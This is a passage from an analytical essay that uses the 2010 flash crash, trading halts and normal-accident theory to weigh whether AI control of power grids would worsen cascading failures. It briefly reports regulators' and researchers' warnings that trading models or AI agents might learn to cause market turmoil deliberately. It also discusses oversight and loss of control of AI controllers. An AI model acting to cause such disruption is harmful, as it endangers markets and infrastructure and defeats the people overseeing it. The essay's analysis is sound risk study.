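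CME Group (2010) objected to the joint report the day after it came out, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, the fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

CME had an interest in defending its market. Its percentages understate the program's effect because they compare its sales with total trading, including contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. The more important measure is how many contracts lacked a buyer who meant to keep them. Later research on CME's records found that between 2:32 and the halt, investors reducing their positions that day sold 33,944 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same minutes, roughly equal to the whole shortfall.

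The sales during the recovery are a better objection. By the regulators' figures, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45, and it sold them while the market was rising. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash without the disappearance of buyers, and their return matters as much to the recovery as anything the seller did. It is also unclear how aggressively the program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that it only posted offers for others to accept, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half its orders accepted the prices buyers were offering.

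*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful study of the high-frequency traders' part in the crash. It uses CME's audit trail of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covers more than 15,000 accounts and shows which were on each side of a trade. Kirilenko and colleagues picked out accounts that traded steadily on the first three days but held little at any time, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. For each second, they measured how each group's holdings moved with the price in that second and the 20 before it. Then they tested whether this relationship changed during the crash.

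How ordinary market makers traded in response to prices changed markedly. For high-frequency traders, only one of the price terms differed significantly while prices fell, about as many as chance would produce. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so together they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

This does not show that the high-frequency traders were blameless. They normally bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, the opposite of what a traditional market maker does. On ordinary days they made about 34 per cent of the sales that took a buyer's standing offer, but 55 per cent of the last such sales before the price dropped to the next level. In a summary for the London School of Economics, the researchers wrote that these traders "are not simply the electronic version of traditional market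 makers". Shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and prices fell sharply at the same time. An earlier draft of the paper concluded that their trading appeared to have worsened the fall, because they competed with the large seller for the few remaining buyers. The published paper avoids claims about cause, since prices and holdings affect each other.

The falling phase lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a change in the few seconds that mattered most. The data also leave out orders that never executed, so they don't show traders withdrawing orders, which is how a market loses its liquidity. Still, the study shows that the most active programs could take part in a crash without malfunctioning or changing strategy.

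Five years later American prosecutors offered another explanation. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the criminal complaint, as Fortune (2015) reported, his orders made up as much as 29 per cent of E-Mini sell orders in the two hours before the crash. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

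Sarao's plea established that he had manipulated the market over several years, but left open whether he had caused the crash. Fortune noted that the market did not crash on the day before, when he traded more than twice as much, or on the day after, when he traded $8.7 billion of contracts. Those totals count only completed trades, so they are weak evidence about the effect of his fake orders. The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that he caused the crash, because he cancelled the fake orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall began. They may well have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, which would make him a contributor. CME Group (2015) stood by its earlier conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash, but offered to review any new information with the CFTC.

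### A better fit for Perrow's theory?

The flash crash fits the idea of a normal accident better than the blackout does. The selling program, the arbitrageurs, the fast traders and the share dealers' safety checks each made sense alone, and hardly anyone foresaw their combined effect. Like the Ohio relays, the safety checks each protected their owner but did harm together, in this case by leaving the market without buyers. Events also moved too fast for people to understand them.

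The flash crash is still not a perfect fit for Perrow's definition of a normal accident. Perrow meant an interaction of several failures, and it is hard to name one component that failed in the crash, unless the decision to ignore price counts. He also wanted to reserve the term for cases in which everyone was trying very hard to play safe, but ignoring price was careless in such a volatile market, and Sarao was breaking the law. The market was also less tightly coupled than it looked. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the fall, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards. A grid operator cannot pause the demand for electricity or undo a blackout.

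The halt is the best evidence in the case for more automation, because no official could have diagnosed the problem and stopped trading in time. CME Group reported that its chief executive, Craig Donohue, credited the halt with giving the market a chance to find liquidity at a crucial moment. The halt came at the very bottom of the fall, and the regulators, who had less to gain, also described prices as steadying once trading resumed. Still, one event cannot show what would have happened without the halt. The halt was also simple, because it depended only on whether prices were about to move too far, not on why they were falling. But it covered only one market, and shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover.

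### Trading halts since 2010

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC had exchanges introduce halts for individual shares. It banned stub quotes later that year and in 2012 approved a more refined system, limit-up limit-down, which started in 2013. The system sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for large companies. A share averaging $40 can then trade only between $38 and $42, so the band would have prevented Accenture shares from selling for one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

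The system had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. The rules triggered 1,278 trading halts that day. According to the SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share, and 220 were in other securities. (The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* wrongly assigned all 1,278 to the funds.) Each affected product therefore stopped trading about three times on average, but 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not stop at all.

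Halts and delayed openings helped cause some of this disorder. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. That morning, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the open. Traders could neither value the funds reliably nor offset the risk of buying them, so fund prices dropped far below the value of their holdings, which triggered halts in the funds too. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, called limit-up limit-down "a primary volatility moderator" but acknowledged that some funds had traded at sharp discounts. InvestmentNews pointed out that delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though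 all of those shares had opened on time.

Regulators now worry about programs that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. This would be closer to a common-mode failure than the 2010 crash was, when programs with different purposes interfered with one another. The committee also said a trading model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed correlated trading among the risks of AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked good data.

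## From these cases to AI control of infrastructure

The argument from these precedents to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Critical infrastructure is tightly coupled, so a local failure can spread quickly.
2. Automatic equipment acts faster than people can intervene.
3. AI adds interactions that operators cannot follow, and faults that many sites share.
4. Autonomous AI control therefore makes cascading failures more likely or more severe.

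Perrow's theory might show that a grid run by AI will eventually have a serious accident, but grids run by relays and people have already had several. The precedents therefore count against AI control only if they give some reason to think AI would do worse.

### Who uses which case

The legal scholar Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they are opaque and very fast. He also feared that operators would learn little from near misses, since people may not know what a near miss looks like in such a system. But he thought the danger was greatest in war and other contests. In healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, he wrote, everyone involved wants safe operation and so has a reason to share lessons. FirstEnergy's example gives reason to doubt this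 exception, because the company also wanted a reliable grid and still neglected its trees and its alarms.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of their day on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future AI to be complex and tightly coupled, so they thought a normal accident was only a matter of time. Their use of Perrow is imprecise in places. They count Chernobyl as a case that followed his pattern, though he refused to. They also cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence of complexity, but complexity in Perrow's sense depends on how a system's parts interact, not on its size. A short program wired to every substation could add far more of it than a huge model that only forecasts tomorrow's demand.

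Williams and Yampolskiy avoid this mistake by rating the AI together with the system around it, separately for each thing the AI can affect. In their version of Perrow's chart, a tightly coupled system has a medium risk of a system accident if its interactions are linear and a catastrophic risk, their highest grade, if they are complex. So if Perrow was right to call grids linear, the rating for an AI-controlled grid depends on how much more complex the AI would make its interactions.

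A different group of writers, interested in how programs can cause harm together, discusses the flash crash. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, uses it as an example of a "normal" failure, in which each algorithm worked as intended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that AI agents would probably have more flexible ways than trading algorithms to exploit such a situation, or even to cause one deliberately.

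Two surveys of AI risk classify the 2010 flash crash in opposite ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because firms took years to adopt automated trading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats it as a small example of sudden collapse. Both descriptions are fair, but because the crash fits either one so easily, it serves more as an illustration than as a test of either account. Grey and Segerie also credit human intervention with restoring stability, but prices began to recover after an automatic trading halt.

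### How tight the coupling is

How tight the coupling is depends on the task. A grid must balance supply and demand continuously, but there are hours or days to catch an error in a demand forecast or maintenance schedule. The first premise therefore holds for control during an emergency, but not for much of the other work that AI could do for a utility.

Where the coupling is tight, a faulty AI is harder to switch off safely in a grid than in a market. An exchange can suspend every trading program at once without physical consequences, but when a utility switches off an AI controller, current keeps flowing and something else has to take over immediately. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore recommend a backup without AI wherever people cannot easily correct the AI or take the system offline. The drawback is that staff must maintain the backup and stay in practice with equipment they rarely use.

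AI may also make separate systems depend on each other. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a power cut can cause an internet outage, which can cause further power cuts. They imagine an AI system controlling the water supply that cools AI data centres. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, make the same point about electricity and telecommunications. A utility that relied on AI in a distant data centre to manage emergencies could lose access to it during a blackout. FirstEnergy's control room in 2003 did not depend on a distant data centre in this way. A utility can avoid the risk by running the AI on its own premises with its own power supply, so the risk depends more on the system's design than on the use of AI as such.

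### Whether people can intervene

Williams and Yampolskiy say that timely intervention depends on the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how well people can observe the system, how closely they are watching, and whether they can correct the problem. The older cases show that a long delay is not enough by itself. Ohio's operators had nearly two hours, but they had no working alarms and few ways to shed load. In Spain, by contrast, operators had only seconds once generators began to disconnect.

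The usual remedy is to require a person's approval. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen between a language model and the controls of a self-driving car, since the pause would loosen the coupling. But this works only when there is time to pause, which a car that needs to brake may not have. Maas doubted the remedy even where there is time. He cited the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, when the human operators trusted a system that had misidentified its targets. Without broader measures, he wrote, keeping a person in the loop at best provides someone to blame and at worst introduces new sources of error. Williams and Yampolskiy add that as automation increases, operators pay less attention and lose the skill to take over.

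These points count against relying on human approval, but not clearly against automation. Kolt and colleagues conclude that manual oversight may be too slow for failures that spread across many systems, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. Anyone who accepts the second premise has to accept roughly this conclusion, because if people are too slow to supervise an AI controller in a cascade, they are also too slow to run the grid without one.

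### Opacity and shared faults

An engineer can check a relay's rule in advance. The relay standard that NERC adopted after 2003 works because a relay's response depends on a few quantities, so one calculation shows whether a heavily loaded line will stay connected. A learned controller might respond to thousands of measurements, and no single calculation would cover it. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* centres its warning on this contrast, saying that machine learning applies patterns from its data in ways people cannot always predict.

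Williams and Yampolskiy describe an early example involving adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the plant they run. Some worked steadily for long periods and then suddenly began to oscillate. Because a controller kept the plant steady, it received too little varied data to keep its internal model accurate, and the model drifted until the oscillation began. The oscillation supplied fresh data, the model corrected itself and the plant settled down.

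A system made of simple parts can still be hard to predict. Every relay in Ohio was easy to understand, yet nobody had worked out what the relays would do together. This is a good reason to doubt that fixed rules are safe. But a network of learned controllers would have the same problem, and engineers would also be unable to predict what each controller would do on its own.

The worry about shared faults is better founded. Kolt and colleagues note that many applications now use the same few large foundation models, which developers adapt to different tasks, so a defect in one model can appear in every application that uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents from different firms may adopt the same strategy without agreeing to, if their developers trained them on overlapping data.

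The same input can also mislead different programs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in April 2013 automatic systems traded on a false message from a hijacked news account, erasing $136 billion from the stock market in minutes. It also describes a simulation, with no attacker involved, in which 400 AI agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. The simulation shows how much damage agents could do if they all sold when prices fell, but it is weaker evidence that real agents would all do so.

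Maas recommended using varied AI designs to prevent shared failures. Whether this works depends on how many failures the grid can withstand. Suppose ten utilities each use an AI controller that has a 10 per cent chance of mishandling a certain rare condition. If all ten controllers are copies of one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all fail together, and otherwise none does. If they are different and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 65 per cent.

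| The grid collapses if | Ten copies of one model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more controllers fail | 10% | 26% |
| Four or more controllers fail | 10% | 1.3% |

Variety among controllers helps if the grid can contain a few local failures, but does harm if it can't. Real controllers would fall somewhere between copies and independent designs, especially if their developers used the same data. Variety also creates another risk, that different programs will interfere with one another, as they did in the flash crash.

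### Compared with relays and tired operators

Opponents of the argument from precedent point out that grid protection is already autonomous. In 2003, relays disconnected fourteen important lines in under five minutes without human approval. The relay on the Sammis-Star line had readings from only that line, and could not distinguish a heavy load from a distant fault. A program that also had readings from neighbouring substations might have done so.

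The record of human operators is no more reassuring. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators dismissed telephone warnings that the data on their own computers would have confirmed. A program that compared the warnings with that data would have found the lines that were out of service within minutes.

This is a strong case for better software, but much of it is not a case for AI, because the obvious remedies for Ohio and Spain don't need machine learning. They include routine checks that the alarms are working in Ohio, and equipment that responds automatically to voltage in Spain.

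The case for AI in particular is that it could handle emergencies that the fixed rules do not fit. Spain's automatic load shedding, for example, was designed for a shortage of generation and may have made matters worse. A controller that could recognise the kind of emergency might have responded more usefully. Maas himself raised the possibility that later AI systems could serve as better monitors and fail-safes.

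The main question is whether AI would recognise such a state. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI copes with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. The Iberian collapse was the first of its kind in Europe, so records of earlier European blackouts would have contained no example. Developers could have simulated one only if they had thought of it, and engineers who had thought of it could also have written a better rule. An AI system would have the advantage over a fixed rule if it could generalise from related cases, but training on ordinary variation is unlikely to be enough. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work by Uesato and colleagues, who tested a learning program on deliberately chosen difficulties instead of random ones and found failures that random testing would almost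 never have revealed.

Another objection is that ordinary regulation will deal with the danger, because the public distrusts AI and everybody can see that handing it an electrical grid is risky. Critics of this view cite the flash crash and August 2015, when the new trading halts added to the disorder. The grid failures are better evidence against it. Engineers knew about the weakness of zone 3 relays before 2003, and some generators in Spain broke existing rules on protection settings. Regulators responded to each failure, usually sensibly, but only after it had happened.

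However, regulators can act before an accident happens. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, the engineering field behind Leveson's criticism of Perrow. Engineers in this field have worked for decades on dangerous systems that are partly controlled by software. Their record weakens any claim that AI accidents are inevitable, as long as someone applies their methods before the equipment goes into service.

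### Tests in simulated grids

Recent experiments give language models access to grid simulators. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) demonstrates GridDebugAgent, a program that can adjust generators, switch lines and cut off customers in a simulated network. Its task is to keep every voltage between 95 and 105 per cent of normal and every line within its rating. In one run it disconnected a line to simulate a failure and found excessive voltage at two points. It then lowered the generators' settings, ran the simulation again and confirmed that no violations remained.

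Checking a remedy in simulation before applying it is a safeguard that relays lack. It requires an accurate model of the grid, which MISO did not have on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, and enough time to run the simulation.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests AI agents on a more demanding skill, finding the pairs of simultaneous failures that would most overload a standard test network with 39 connection points. A network with 50 lines has 1,225 possible pairs, and one with 10,000 lines has about 50 million. Each agent may check only a limited number of pairs, and a hidden program scores its report by recalculating the physics. The developers tested four language-model agents, three run on local machines and one from OpenAI, alongside simple scripted methods. The agents differed in how many dangerous pairs they found. They also differed in clerical matters, such as whether they repeated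 checks, formally submitted an answer and supported their reports with evidence. Clerical slips like these are harmless in a planning study that an engineer will read, but a controller that failed to submit its answer could fail to act.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) comes closest to autonomous control. It combines language models with numerical solvers to find and correct violations without help. Its developers tried it on three standard test networks and present it as exploratory work. It is also designed to retrain its language models on data from its own operation. That could help it adapt to a changing grid, but a controller that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when engineers approved it.

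GridDebugAgent's demonstration and the PowerAgentBench-SS trial both study a grid after it has settled into a steady state. A cascade happens in seconds and depends on the order in which equipment disconnects, so neither test shows how an agent would behave during one. The PowerAgentBench-SS trial also used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, so it could not have represented the Iberian collapse. For now, the results are better evidence about AI as an adviser to planners than as a controller in an emergency. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an agent for studying new connections to the grid, calls language-model agents for power system operations an early-stage technology.

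### What operators use AI for

Utilities use AI to balance load and detect abnormal behaviour on the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists a wider range of uses across critical infrastructure, including dashboards that supplement existing control software, real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. These labels don't specify the most important detail, which is whether a program makes a change itself or suggests it to an operator. "Load management" could mean either, and the two are very different under Perrow's theory.

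Several specialists think AI is being adopted faster than precautions are being taken. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor the equipment it affects. Lee has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the failure he describes also left FirstEnergy's operators without alarms in 2003.

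Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", with four modes of oversight that depend on a task's complexity, its risk and how severe a failure would be. This is more sensible than a single rule for all infrastructure. On a grid, though, it faces Perrow's dilemma, because the tasks with the most severe consequences often leave the least time for oversight. Limits that engineers set beforehand, such as a maximum load the AI may disconnect, would have to replace much of the supervision used elsewhere.

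Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators and governments should add such safeguards now, while they are still building AI into infrastructure. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to intervene or return to the old way of working.
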